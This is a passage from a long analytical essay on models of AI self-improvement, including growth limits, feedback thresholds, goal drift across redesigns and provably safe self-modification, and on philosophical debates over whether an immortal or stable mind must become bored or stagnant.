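An example with invented numbers shows the effect of a minimum round length. Suppose each round raises ability by 10 per cent. The first round takes 26 weeks, and each later round is 10 per cent shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one week. The first 31 rounds take just under five years and make the system 19 times as capable. If the rounds could keep getting shorter, ability would reach infinity ten weeks later. With the one-week minimum, ability grows only 2.6-fold in those ten weeks,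 although it would grow about 142-fold in a full year at that pace.

This sequence assumes that each round adds a fixed percentage. If each added a fixed amount instead, growth at the minimum generation time would be linear.

The last phase follows from adding a ceiling, K, to exponential growth:

dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A ÷ K)

When ability is a tenth of the ceiling, its percentage growth rate is still 90 per cent of the original, so the ceiling has little effect. At half the ceiling the rate has halved, and it falls towards zero as ability approaches the ceiling. Physics is only one possible source of a ceiling. A system might also reach the best performance that its type of chip or neural network allows, run short of training data, or become too complex to improve further. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at quite different levels.

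### A reproduction number for improvements

Epidemiologists use a reproduction number to tell whether an outbreak will grow. It is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

In the ratio R = χa/σ, a is how strongly a gain in AI capability would raise the productivity of later research if none of the effect were lost, χ is the share of this effect that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes as capability rises. Suppose that a small gain could make research 6 per cent more productive, that half of this reaches the next system, and that the remaining problems are 2 per cent harder. Then R is 0.5 × 6 ÷ 2, or 1.5. The effect of a gain grows from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1,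 as it is here, and fades when R is below 1.

Burtsev notes that the threshold is closely related to the condition that Cunningham and colleagues found. His model adds the delay before an improvement returns as better research. Spending more on research doesn't change R, because it speeds up both the feedback and the arrival of harder problems. It does make the amplification faster, but only up to a limit:

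fastest rate of amplification = ln R ÷ delay

At this limit, an extra gain is multiplied by R once per delay, because it can't contribute to the next gain until it is part of a working successor. If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, an extra gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however much money is spent. Cutting the delay to one month would raise that maximum to about 130-fold.

Progress can therefore be fast without amplifying itself, for example when a laboratory hires many people. A loop that has just passed the threshold may also look like ordinary progress for some time.

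R can also fall back below 1. Burtsev simulated a field where capability has a fixed upper limit and problems get harder as capability approaches it. He varied only the feedback strength, a, and kept the delay at six months. The peak values of R in the table follow from his formula.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Peak R | Years to reach half the limit | Years to reach 80 per cent of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
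| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The years are illustrations, since nobody has measured a, χ or σ. He chose the 24 years in the first row to match surveys of when experts expect human-level AI, which he represented as half the limit. The differences between rows are more informative. Even when R never exceeds 0.18, feedback brings capability to 80 per cent of the limit 22 years sooner. When R peaks at 1.06, it falls back below 1 well before capability reaches half the limit, but the lead it gave remains.

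A scientific breakthrough that raised the limit would make progress easier again and could push R back above 1. Growth might then come in several bursts, separated by slower periods.

Laboratories can also push one another over the threshold. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's discoveries, the pair has an R of 1.1. Measuring each company separately could therefore miss a loop that runs through the whole industry.

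### When improvements arrive at random

All these models give a definite date for each level of capability. Research is less regular, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* adds chance to the power law. Each improvement multiplies capability by a fixed factor and arrives after a random wait, which tends to be shorter the more capable the system is.

In this model, capability is certain to reach infinity in a finite time if r is above 1, and never does if r is 1 or below. Chance does not change this threshold, but it replaces the single date for reaching infinity with a range of possible dates. The table uses Chan and colleagues' estimates, with capability initially growing at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months. The last two columns concern an observer who must distinguish accelerating progress from steady exponential growth, with a 5 per cent risk of error either way.

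| Each improvement multiplies capability by | Average time to infinity | Middle 90 per cent of outcomes | Improvements the observer needs to see | Average time left at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | 130 | 10.1 months |
| 1.1 | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 30 | 5.6 months |
| 2 | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 9 | 1.7 months |
| 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 5 | 0.3 months |

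The date is fairly predictable when progress consists of many small steps, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. If progress depends on a few large discoveries, the date could fall almost anywhere within several years, and an observer learns about the acceleration only near the end.

The forecast doesn't become more accurate in relative terms as the date approaches. If each improvement doubles capability, the time left always averages 4.2 times the expected wait for the next doubling, and nine times out of ten it falls between 2.1 and 7.1 times that wait. This range is about 10 to 32 months when the expected wait is 4.5 months, and about two to seven weeks when the wait has fallen to a week.

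A government that needed 12 months to prepare, and wanted a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time, would have to start while the expected wait was at least 5.6 months. The 4.5 months in the example is too short, because it would leave a 14 per cent chance that capability reached infinity within the year.

When each improvement speeds up the next only slightly, the observer needs about four times as many improvements if that speed-up is an eighth as large. Each improvement has a smaller effect, but the difference from steady growth accumulates, so later observations are more informative than early ones. Four times as many speed-ups, each an eighth as large, add up to about half as much total acceleration, so smaller steps give an earlier warning.

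The detection test strongly favours the observer, who knows the initial rate of progress and how strong any acceleration would be, and who sees every improvement as it arrives. A real observer would instead see product releases and incomplete test results. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations would be enough to detect it reliably.

Not knowing r adds much more uncertainty. Fitting a probability distribution to Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and excluding values of r at or below 1 gives a median wait of about 17 months and a 15 per cent chance of a wait longer than five years. The average wait is infinite, because values of r just above 1 give enormously long waits. As with Burtsev's scenarios, the dates illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

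### Overshoot and chaos

Chance affects only the timing in that model, because every improvement is positive. Growth can also become irregular without any chance at all. In mathematics, a system is chaotic if it follows a fixed rule, never settles into a repeating pattern, and turns tiny differences in its starting point into large ones later. The standard example is the logistic map:

x(n+1) = x(n) + g × x(n) × (1 − x(n))

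Let x be a mind's ability as a share of the level it can sustain, and let g be the strength of the gain. Each round changes x by g × x × (1 − x), so the mind improves when x is below 1 and loses ability when x is above 1. If g is 2.8 and x starts at 0.5, the first round raises x to 0.5 + 2.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.2, and the second lowers it to 1.2 − 2.8 × 1.2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.53.

| Round | g = 1.8 | g = 2.3 | g = 2.8 |
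|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

At 1.8 the overshoots get smaller and ability settles at 1. At 2.3 it eventually alternates between about 0.69 and 1.18. At 2.8 it is chaotic. Two histories that start at 0.5 and 0.501 stay within 0.03 of each other for 11 rounds, but by round 17 one is at 0.78 and the other at 1.11. Even an observer who knew the rule exactly would therefore fail to predict ability far ahead.

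This map becomes chaotic only if a gain overshoots the limit and the correction that follows is also too large. Chaos begins when g is about 2.57, at which point a mind far below its limit would become more than three and a half times as able in a single round. It also depends on growth happening in separate rounds. Ord's equation for the approach to a plateau is the continuous version of the same rule, and it never overshoots, because the gain shrinks to nothing as ability reaches the limit.

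The purely reinforcing loops in the earlier models have no such correction, so more ability now always means more ability after the next round. Harder problems slow these loops down, and a growth spurt can end, but neither makes ability fall. A delay alone is not enough to cause swings. Burtsev's model includes a delay, but when R passes 1, a small extra gain starts to grow steadily instead of swinging up and down.

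The economist Richard Day showed in *Irregular Growth Cycles* (1982) that ordinary economic growth could in theory become chaotic. He started with a standard model in which people save part of their output and invest it in capital, then added a drawback to having a great deal of capital, such as pollution that hurts productivity. Beyond some point, more capital then lowers output, leaving less to invest in the next period. In the simplest case his equation reduces to the logistic map, and the economy can fluctuate irregularly without any outside shocks. He did not show that chaos caused actual business cycles.

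Self-enhancement could conceivably work similarly. A laboratory might add AI-written code faster than anyone could check it, then spend the next development cycle repairing it. But no measurement so far shows a self-enhancing system repeatedly overshooting a limit and falling back. Stockfish's uneven progress fits occasional discoveries better than chaos. METR's agents almost stopped improving the training of NanoGPT, but they did not overshoot and fall back. The records are also short and noisy, so chaos would be hard to tell from ordinary bad luck.

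### Errors that build up

Repeated redesign can also go wrong without overshoot, because mistakes accumulate. Suppose each redesign has a 99 per cent chance of leaving a mind's goals intact. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance that the goals survive 100 redesigns is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. That chance rises to about 90 per cent if each redesign is 99.9 per cent reliable, and to about 99 per cent if each is 99.99 per cent reliable.

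A mind that redesigns itself once a week goes through 100 redesigns in less than two years, whereas 100 human generations of 25 years take 2,500 years. So the more often a mind redesigns itself, the more reliably each redesign must preserve its goals for them to last the same length of time.

A test that caught and reversed nine errors in ten would raise the 37 per cent to about 90 per cent. Comparing each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor would also help, since changes too small to notice individually can add up to a large one. But errors may not be independent. If a redesign damages the part of the mind that checks for errors, later versions may approve the same mistake every time.

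Errors in ability are easier to catch than errors in goals, because they tend to make a system fail at its tasks, while a system whose goals had changed slightly might still pass every test of skill. But errors in ability can also be missed, even in mathematics, which has unusually clear standards of correctness. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* describes how, in October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by one of its models, and withdrew three a day later after somebody found a sign error.

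### Proving that a redesign is safe

A mind could avoid this build-up of errors by accepting only changes that it has proved to be good. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber developed this idea in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine is a program that works on its ordinary tasks while searching for proofs about itself. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its environment and a utility function, which scores outcomes. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that making the change now has a higher expected score than continuing to search.

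The machine evaluates every change by its current goals, including changes to the goals themselves. If the axioms are true and the hardware works, it will not replace its goals by mistake.

A machine with this guarantee may hardly ever improve, because it is extremely difficult to prove that a change to a complex program will be useful in the real world. AI researchers usually find out whether a new model design works by training it and testing the result, which gives evidence but no proof. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must also ignore some good changes because their value can be impossible to prove from its axioms, a consequence of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If the axioms are wrong about the world, a valid proof can still approve a harmful change. The method also protects the machine's goal just as firmly if that goal was badly chosen.

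A mind faces a further problem when it wants to build a successor that reasons as it does. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A "tiling" agent approves building similar agents with the same goals, so that the pattern can repeat like tiles on a floor. The parent can't foresee everything a more intelligent successor will do, so it has to trust the successor in general, on the grounds that the successor will act only when it has proved that an action serves the goal.

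To rely on a successor's proofs, the parent must first prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same logical system, the parent must in effect prove that its own proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem rules this out. A consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. A Gödel machine would face the same obstacle if its justification for a new proof searcher rested solely on the reliability of the proofs the searcher would find.

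The parent could still trust a successor that used a weaker logical system. But that successor would need its own successor to use an even weaker one, and after enough generations the system would be too weak to reason with. An agent that lost some reasoning power with every redesign would be a poor candidate for sustained self-improvement.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round this. In one, the agent's logic contains a number whose value it never specifies, and each agent trusts its successor's conclusions with that number reduced by one. Because the number is never fixed, every generation can use the same rules and trust never visibly runs out. They considered this only a partial answer, because it avoids the obstacle without fully explaining why an agent should trust its own reasoning.

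Their main results also concern agents that act on proofs in a world without chance. They could extend these results to worlds the agent knows only in part, but they described their version for probabilities as very crude. A real mind would have to choose its successors on uncertain evidence, and they left open what rule it should use.

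## Whether a mind that lasts must become bored

A mind that kept its goals through every redesign might eventually become a stable mind, one whose capability has levelled off and whose goals and structure persist. That stability may lead to boredom. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that anyone who kept one character for ever would eventually become intolerably bored. Boredom is a felt lack of interest. It differs from stagnation, the absence of new learning or achievement, which a mind may not feel.

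Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos, or EM, is the daughter of a sixteenth-century court physician who gave her an elixir of life. She has been 42 for 300 years, and nothing gives her joy. "In the end it is the same," she says, "singing and silence." She refuses another dose and dies.

Williams rested his case on a distinction between two kinds of desire, not on the play, which can't show that everyone would end up like EM. A conditional desire assumes that life will go on. Someone who expects to be alive next week wants food and shelter for that week, but wanting them gives no reason to be alive. A categorical desire, such as longing to finish a book or see a child grow up, gives someone a reason to go on living. EM had run out of categorical desires because everything that could make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her.

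### The dilemma

On Williams's account, living for ever is worth wanting only if it meets two conditions. The person in the distant future must really be me, and not just someone similar. That person's life must also appeal to me, given the aims I have now. He argued that no endless human life is likely to meet both:

- If my character stays the same, my experiences will eventually cover everything that a person of that character can care about, and I will be bored.
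- If my character changes enough to prevent this, it is unclear why the later life should appeal to me now, or even whether the person living it is still me.

The argument requires only that EM has been through every *sort* of thing that matters to her, so that each new love affair feels like one she has already had. She need not have met every person or heard every song. According to a summary by John Danaher for IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that if categorical desires run out, they do so because a life has gone on too long, and a very long finite life would be enough.

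### Pleasures that can be repeated

In the best-known reply, *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), the philosopher John Martin Fischer objects that Williams writes as if an immortal had to find one endlessly absorbing activity. Almost anything becomes dull if we do nothing else, but an endless life could mix friendship, work, music and food as an ordinary life does.

Fischer then distinguishes two kinds of pleasure. Some exhaust themselves. A woman who climbs Mount Whitney to prove that she can overcome her fear of heights may be deeply satisfied and have no wish to climb it again. Other pleasures are repeatable. We can enjoy them fully and still want them again later, as with his example of Bach's second partita for solo violin. Repeatable pleasures need spacing, since even eating lobster three times a day would soon become tiresome. But he sees no reason why well-spaced pleasures should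 ever stop being enjoyable, or stop giving people a reason to go on living.

This seems right about an ordinary lifetime, but spacing may only hide a slow decline in interest. Suppose a listener loves 2,000 pieces of music and plays one a day in rotation, so that each returns every five and a half years. Suppose also that each hearing of a piece permanently removes a thousandth of the listener's remaining interest in it.

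| Time | Hearings of each piece | Interest left |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 11 | 99% |
| 1,000 years | 183 | 83% |
| 10,000 years | 1,825 | 16% |
| 100,000 years | 18,250 | almost none |

The numbers are invented, but they show why human experience can't settle the matter. Nobody would notice a loss of 1 per cent over 60 years, so a pleasure could seem perfectly repeatable and still run out. The reply works over any length of time only if interest recovers completely between hearings, interest stops falling at some level, or the listener finds new pieces as the old ones fade.

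Repeatable pleasures also have to support categorical desires. The philosopher Corliss Lamont wrote that he still loved water after drinking it for 62 years. That is good evidence that repetition need not be boring, but thirst is a conditional desire, and hardly anyone lives in order to drink water. Music and love are better candidates for repeatable pleasures that give people a reason to live.

### Whether an endless life needs a higher standard

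Williams thought that an endless life would need something to make boredom unthinkable. Fischer calls this a double standard. We consider ordinary lives well worth living although they include long periods of boredom and even pain, so he sees no reason why an immortal life should have to be fascinating at every moment.

One could defend Williams by arguing that the problem is permanent boredom, not occasional boredom. If permanent boredom begins at some point in an endless life, a finite good period is followed by an infinite bored one. Ten thousand happy years followed by endless boredom would be a bad life overall, in a way that no ordinary life with some dull years is.

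August Gorman offers a reading of Williams that avoids the double standard. Gorman concludes that even the best version of the argument supports only the weaker claim that, although some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. The bet is less bad if a person can withdraw from it. EM's elixir lasted 300 years and she was free to refuse the next dose, so someone in her position never has to commit to living forever.

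Lost interests may also come back. The philosopher Jeremy Wisnewski argued that a life could still be worth living if it included periods without any categorical desires, because some of those desires can return. Burley (2009) replies that Wisnewski's imagined cases fail to show this. Someone who had lost every categorical desire would also need a reason to wait for one to return. But people who recover from depression often regain interests they thought they had lost permanently, so losing all interest at one time is poor evidence that the loss will last.

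### Projects without an end

Some projects have no obvious end. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works and may never learn everything or tire of learning. Big Questions Online's *How Does a Belief in Immortality Affect the Way We Live Now?* (2014) imagines someone who sets out to read every novel worth reading. By the time this reader finished, novelists would have written many more.

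In *Immortality and Boredom* (2014), Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin think that Williams's side wrongly pictures life as a library with a large but fixed number of books. New diseases appear while doctors are curing the old ones, and new people are born who might become friends. Even if physicists completed a theory of everything, people could still apply it to practical problems.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan had anticipated part of this reply. He granted that after a million years of mathematics there would still be problems he had not solved, but thought they would no longer be new in a way that could interest him. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that this treats paintings and friendships as sources of information that we can use up. They say much of the value lies in the experience itself, and that a person who has lived longer may find something new in a familiar book. Their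 answer is convincing for friendship but weaker for mathematics, where much of the pleasure comes from learning something new. Even an unlimited supply of problems might contain only a limited number of interesting ones.

A related reply starts from what people value. A desire to visit Venice ends when we get there, but someone who values friendship doesn't stop valuing it after making a friend. Mitchell-Yellin argues in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* that once we think about values instead of desires, the main threat is that the world will change until it no longer offers what a person values, rather than satisfaction or repetition. A devoted speaker of a language might outlive everyone else who spoke it. That would be a real loss, but the speaker's character wouldn't be the cause, and long-lived companions could prevent it.

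A person might also keep caring about projects but never start them. The philosopher Todd May argued that with endless time there would always be a later chance to become a novelist, and much of life would therefore lose its urgency. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call the resulting listlessness "motivation-boredom" and distinguish it from the "content-boredom" of someone like EM, who no longer cares about anything.

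They reply that the only earthly immortality people could reasonably hope for is medical immortality, meaning freedom from ageing and disease. Accidents would still kill people, so nobody could be sure of always having more time. They cite an estimate by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that a medical immortal would live 5,775 years on average.

This risk of death gives only a weak reason to hurry. If it stayed constant, someone who postponed a novel for ten years would have about a one in 580 chance of dying before starting it, and someone who had survived 5,000 years could still expect to live another 5,775. Their stronger reply is that many opportunities pass however long a person lives. For example, a child takes its first steps only once, and an immortal in pain still wants relief now.

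Some philosophers worry that a life without an ending could not have the kind of meaning that a story has. Gorman (2022) discusses this worry in *Holism, Particularity, and the Vividness of Life*, in response to a book by Fischer. An ending can change the meaning of what came before, as when a failed business turns out to have taught its owner how to build a successful one. But this requires only that the story of the business ends, so a life that never ends could still contain any number of completed stories.

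### How much change a person can survive

All these replies assume that character stays roughly the same. If it changes, whether the later person is still me depends partly on what makes someone the same person. If having the same body is enough, I remain the same person even if all my interests change. If identity requires a chain of overlapping memories and intentions, I survive gradual change but may not survive a sudden replacement of my whole character.

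Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who wrote about personal identity, distinguished a chain of overlapping connections from direct connections between two distant points on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mind keeps 90 per cent of its interests through each decade and replaces the rest. It changes little from one decade to the next, but it has only 35 per cent of its original interests after a century, 4 per cent after 300 years, and fewer than three in 100,000 after 1,000 years.

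Fischer thinks that people can still value such a future if they approve of how the changes come about. A person who loves Manhattan at 30 may expect to prefer somewhere warm and quiet at 70 without thinking that death would be better than becoming that older person. For Fischer, each change must come from reflecting on experience in light of the character one has at the time, which rules out brainwashing.

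This is a good answer for the next few decades. Over a thousand years, though, each version of a person could approve of the next even if the first would find little to care about in the last. Gradual change may therefore preserve identity without meeting the condition that the distant life must appeal to the person choosing now.

But a changing character does not lead to boredom. At every point in the thousand years, the mind has interests and a reason to live for another decade. Williams may be right that nobody today has a reason to want the life their successor will lead in the year 3000, but the successor can be fully engaged in it. The dilemma therefore works better as an argument against wanting immortality now than as a prediction that a lasting mind will become bored.

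Forgetting could also renew interest. 1000-Word Philosophy describes the suggestion that people could "recycle" their categorical desires once they had forgotten satisfying them. EM might enjoy her first love affair again if she no longer remembered it, but she would also lose what it had taught her. If she forgot everything once a century, her life would be hard to distinguish from the lives of a series of separate people.

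Williams also worried that someone wholly absorbed in intellectual inquiry forever would lose themselves in another sense, and doubted whether anything about that future would belong to this particular person. Fischer replies that being absorbed only means thinking about something other than oneself. A mathematician who forgets to eat is still the one having the thoughts. This reply seems to succeed, because what an experience is about is different from who has it.

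### Boredom as a signal

Psychologists have studied boredom mainly as an everyday experience. Wolff, Radtke and Martarelli, in *Same Same but Different* (2022), note that researchers and other people often struggle to say what it is. One common account treats it as a useful signal. In-Mind's *Bug or feature?* describes boredom as a sign that we are wasting our resources, which drives us to change what we are doing. Boredom, much like hunger, feels unpleasant because that gives us a reason to act.

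Similarly, Williams thought that boredom could be almost like a perception, a correct response to a poor relationship with one's surroundings. But the psychological account of boredom as a signal makes his conclusion less certain, because it doesn't settle what the present activity is being compared with. If the comparison is with the best alternative, boredom should fade when every alternative is equally familiar. If it is with how exciting life used to be, boredom could last forever.

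Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, use another psychological distinction against Williams. They distinguish situational boredom, which is a response to particular circumstances such as a long airport delay, from habitual boredom, which is a lasting disposition to find life dull. Williams's argument needs the habitual kind, since someone bored by a delay can still love life. They argue that, on a realistic account of what causes boredom, he has not shown that even an unchanging person would have to become habitually bored.

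A defender of Williams could reply that in a long enough life, even someone with no disposition to boredom might be bored all the time, because every available situation might have become dull. But the distinction between being bored by a situation and being disposed to boredom still shows that Williams can't simply infer that we would tire of life from the fact that we tire of a song.

Post45's *Bored As Hell* applies research on boredom to immortality, including work on "boredom proneness", the tendency to be bored often. According to the essay, boredom would likely be a serious problem if medicine ever prolonged life indefinitely. Such studies can show who becomes bored easily and under what conditions. They can also test whether people who repeat an activity for decades lose interest in it, and whether they lose interest in everything else too.

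Studies of ageing can't follow anyone for 342 years, the age of Elina Makropulos, the character Bernard Williams discusses, who still has the body of a 42-year-old. The longest human life on record lasted 122 years, and its last decades were spent in an old body. Illness, retirement and the deaths of friends all affect how interesting life is in old age, so boredom among the very old might come from any of these rather than from the number of years lived. Enthusiasm among the very old would be equally hard to interpret, because knowing that little time remains may make that time more precious.

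In a second article, *Immortality and Meaning* (2009), Burley concludes that neither side of the debate has firm grounds for its claims, and suspects that the debate itself may be incoherent. The first judgement seems fair. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin point out that some people seem to find almost everything interesting, but no such person has lived more than about a century, so their example doesn't show whether that interest would last through a much longer life.

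### What the conclusion needs

A lasting mind must end in permanent boredom only if all of these are true:

1. The mind keeps a fixed character, which limits the sorts of things it can care about.
2. It lives long enough to go through them all, and the world doesn't keep supplying new ones.
3. Its interest in each of them eventually fades and never recovers.
4. When no interests are left, it feels bored.

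Any stable mind, human or not, satisfies the first half of premise 1 by definition. Whether it also satisfies premise 2 depends on its goals and surroundings. A mind that wants to prove one theorem can finish, but one that wants to keep a city's water clean has new work every day.

Premise 3 relies heavily on human memory and the human taste for novelty. Repetition is tedious only to a mind that remembers something of the earlier occasions, and perhaps only to one that prefers new things. Premise 4 relies on human motivation. Boredom prompts people to find better uses for their attention, but another kind of mind might redirect its attention by calculation and feel nothing, or might edit the feeling out.

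Enhancement could also bring boredom sooner. A mind with perfect recall would never return to a pleasure it had half forgotten, and a mind better at finding patterns would notice sooner that a new experience resembled an old one. If such a mind also ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, it would live through EM's extra 300 years in less than four months.

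## How a stable mind could avoid stagnation

A mind needs little memory to go a long time without repeating itself exactly. Aaronson points out in *Consciousness Is Finite (But I Don't Mind)* that a computer with n bits of memory has at most 2^n possible states, and so does a mind with n bits. If nothing new reaches the mind from outside and each state determines the next, the mind will loop forever once it repeats a state. It needs at least log₂(t) bits to get through t steps without a repeat, so each extra bit doubles the longest time it can go without one.

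Remembering everything takes far more storage, because the memory must grow in proportion to time. The table is for a hypothetical mind that changes state a trillion times a second and records one gigabyte of memories a day. In the last column, the mind lets old memories fade, keeping the latest year in full, half of the year before, a third of the year before that, and so on.

| Time | To avoid repeating a state | To remember everything | To remember with fading |
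|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 65 bits | 365 gigabytes | 365 gigabytes |
| 1,000 years | 75 bits | 365 terabytes | 2.7 terabytes |
| 1 billion years | 95 bits | 365 million terabytes | 7.8 terabytes |
| 10^100 years | 397 bits | more bits than the observable universe has atoms | 84 terabytes |

The 397 bits in the bottom row could store about 50 letters of text. But states can differ without differing in any interesting way. A mind with a 397-bit counter could go 10^100 years without repeating a state, even if its thoughts repeated every minute.

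Exact repetition is also a remote danger for a large mind. One with 10^15 bits, running at the same speed, could avoid repeating a state for a number of years about 300 trillion digits long. It would lose its past, or run out of new kinds of things to learn, long before it ran out of states.

In *Time without end* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson called immortality with a finite memory "highly unsatisfactory" because an immortal would have to erase every trace of its origins to make room for new experience. According to *Scientific Eschatology*, he proposed storing memories in the angles between stars, which could hold more as the universe expanded. However, Krauss and Starkman calculate in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that, apart from possible exotic effects of gravity, a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of information and so can carry out only a finite number of different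 computations.

### Learning new kinds of structure

A better test of novelty is whether a mind learns anything. In *Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) tried to describe at least one activity that could stay enjoyable for ever, and chose solving complex new problems. He later wrote a series of blog posts on the subject, which he collected in 2009.

In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky concludes that learning is fun but "uses up fun". His main example is the Rubik's Cube. Someone who has never seen anything like it can learn several general ideas from solving it. One is that a fixed sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone. Another is parity, which rules out some arrangements of the pieces. A second scrambled cube or a larger one teaches much less, because the same ideas apply.

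Yudkowsky accepts that a more intelligent mind exhausts any particular problem faster, because it notices patterns sooner. But he thinks it also has more problems to enjoy. A chimpanzee can't understand a Rubik's Cube at all, and in his view the range of things humans can enjoy is larger than the chimpanzee's by much more than the fourfold difference in brain size. Learning also brings new problems within reach. For example, solving the cube makes it easier to invent group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. On this view, a mind always has interesting problems between the trivial and the impossible, and both boundaries move as it improves.

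Yudkowsky claimed in 2002 that the supply of fun grows exponentially as intelligence rises in equal steps. He admitted he couldn't prove it, and one comparison between two species is weak evidence for any growth law, especially without a scale for intelligence. He later argued that even if the supply grew only with the square of a mind's size, each level would offer more than anyone could bear to explore before moving on. The mind could then choose its own pace, as long as it grew quickly enough to make sense of what it had already learned.

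The supply of deep ideas might still run out, leaving only facts such as the product of 845 and 109. Yudkowsky's best evidence against this comes from the "busy beaver" numbers. A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer, and the busy beaver number for N is the most steps that any such machine with N internal states can take before it stops. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and the fifth is 47,176,870, as an online collaboration of mathematicians and amateurs proved in 2024. No single program can compute the whole sequence, so a mind can't learn one method and keep using it for ever.

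The argument shows that mathematics never runs out of problems, but not that the problems stay interesting. Yudkowsky himself calls it suggestive rather than conclusive.

### How fast the mind would have to grow

How fast a mind must grow depends on how much improvement it wants. In *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky considers a mind that wants its life to get 2 per cent better every year, and supposes that the value of its life grows with the cube of its size. Its size must then grow by about 0.66 per cent a year, or tenfold every 350 years. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so a mind that started as a single atom would run out of matter after about 28,000 years, and one that started with the roughly 10^26 atoms of a human brain would run out after about 19,000.

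If it instead added matter equal to one human brain each year, the same atoms would last 10^54 years. But the percentage gain would shrink, from 100 per cent in the first year to 0.1 per cent in the thousandth. People tend to notice proportional differences, a pattern known as Weber's law, so a mind with human senses might stop noticing any improvement.

A life can contain something new every year without getting better every year. Another reason Yudkowsky gives for exponential growth is that larger minds may form larger memories and so need to grow larger still. A mind could avoid this by keeping the part that thinks the same size and enlarging only its archive, which would then grow linearly.

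A stable mind may need very few new ideas to keep learning from new problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mind knows 1,000 ideas, that every set of three makes a problem with its own lesson, and that it solves one problem a day. The roughly 166 million sets would last 455,000 years. Learning one more idea would add 499,500 sets, or another 1,368 years, so the mind would need a new idea only once every 14 centuries, and less often as its stock grew. If only one set in a thousand had its own lesson, the original ideas would last 455 years and a new one would add about 16 months.

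The number of separate lessons therefore matters much more than the number of possible problems, and nobody knows how to count the lessons. A mind of fixed size that forgets nothing must eventually run out of room for new ones. Perry (2004) regards endlessly repeating such a limited set of experiences as stagnation, not true immortality. He wants endless personal growth, with continual recall of a growing past. This requires memory to keep growing, but not at any minimum percentage rate, and it doesn't require intelligence to grow at all.

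Slow growth still takes matter and energy that other minds could use, and each enlargement, like any redesign, risks changing the mind's goals by mistake. A mind that became more intelligent would also stop being a stable mind in the strict sense, because its capability would no longer be constant.

### Forgetting

A mind that can't grow could make room for new memories by forgetting old ones. Hal Finney (2002), a programmer, discussed an extreme version of this on a mailing list. A closed mind with a fixed memory could escape a repeating loop by making random choices, but it would still have a fixed number of states and wouldn't remember its route through them. He compared this to reliving every day of one's life in random order, without knowing that any of them had happened before.

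Robert Bradbury, replying to a similar point in the same discussion, saw little problem with reliving a life if he didn't know he had already lived it. *The Immortal's Dilemma* (2015), a blog post, questions whether endless forgetful repetition is what anyone hoped for from immortality. The two address different worries. Complete forgetting can prevent boredom but not stagnation, because the mind ends each round where it began.

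Partial forgetting sacrifices less knowledge. Someone who has forgotten who committed the murder in a detective story can enjoy it again without forgetting how to read. A mind with good control over its memory could erase the details that spoil a surprise and keep its skills and general ideas. But those general ideas make later problems easy, so this works better for novels and games than for mathematics. A mind that wanted to rediscover parity would have to forget the concept and much of what it had built on it.

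The fading memory in the table is another compromise. After a billion years, the memory of the first year of life would have shrunk to 365 bytes, or about 60 words. The mind would know roughly where it came from but remember almost nothing of what that year was like.

### New tastes

A mind could change what it enjoys instead of changing its memories. Greg Egan imagined this in his science fiction novel *Permutation City*. Peer, a character who lives as software, has carved 162,329 table legs and finds nothing more satisfying. His "exoself", a program that manages his mind, gives him a new passion at random intervals. Earlier passions led him to write more than 300 comic operas and to study the brain for 67 years.

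Yudkowsky finds the passage horrifying. Peer learns nothing from the next table leg that he didn't learn from the others, and Yudkowsky thinks a mind that changes so little is scarcely experiencing time. One reader of his post replied that Peer's passions are random, so the table legs don't show that he has exhausted everything else. That is a fair defence of Peer's world, but if his exoself can make anything engrossing, Peer can no longer use his interest in an activity to judge whether it is worth doing.

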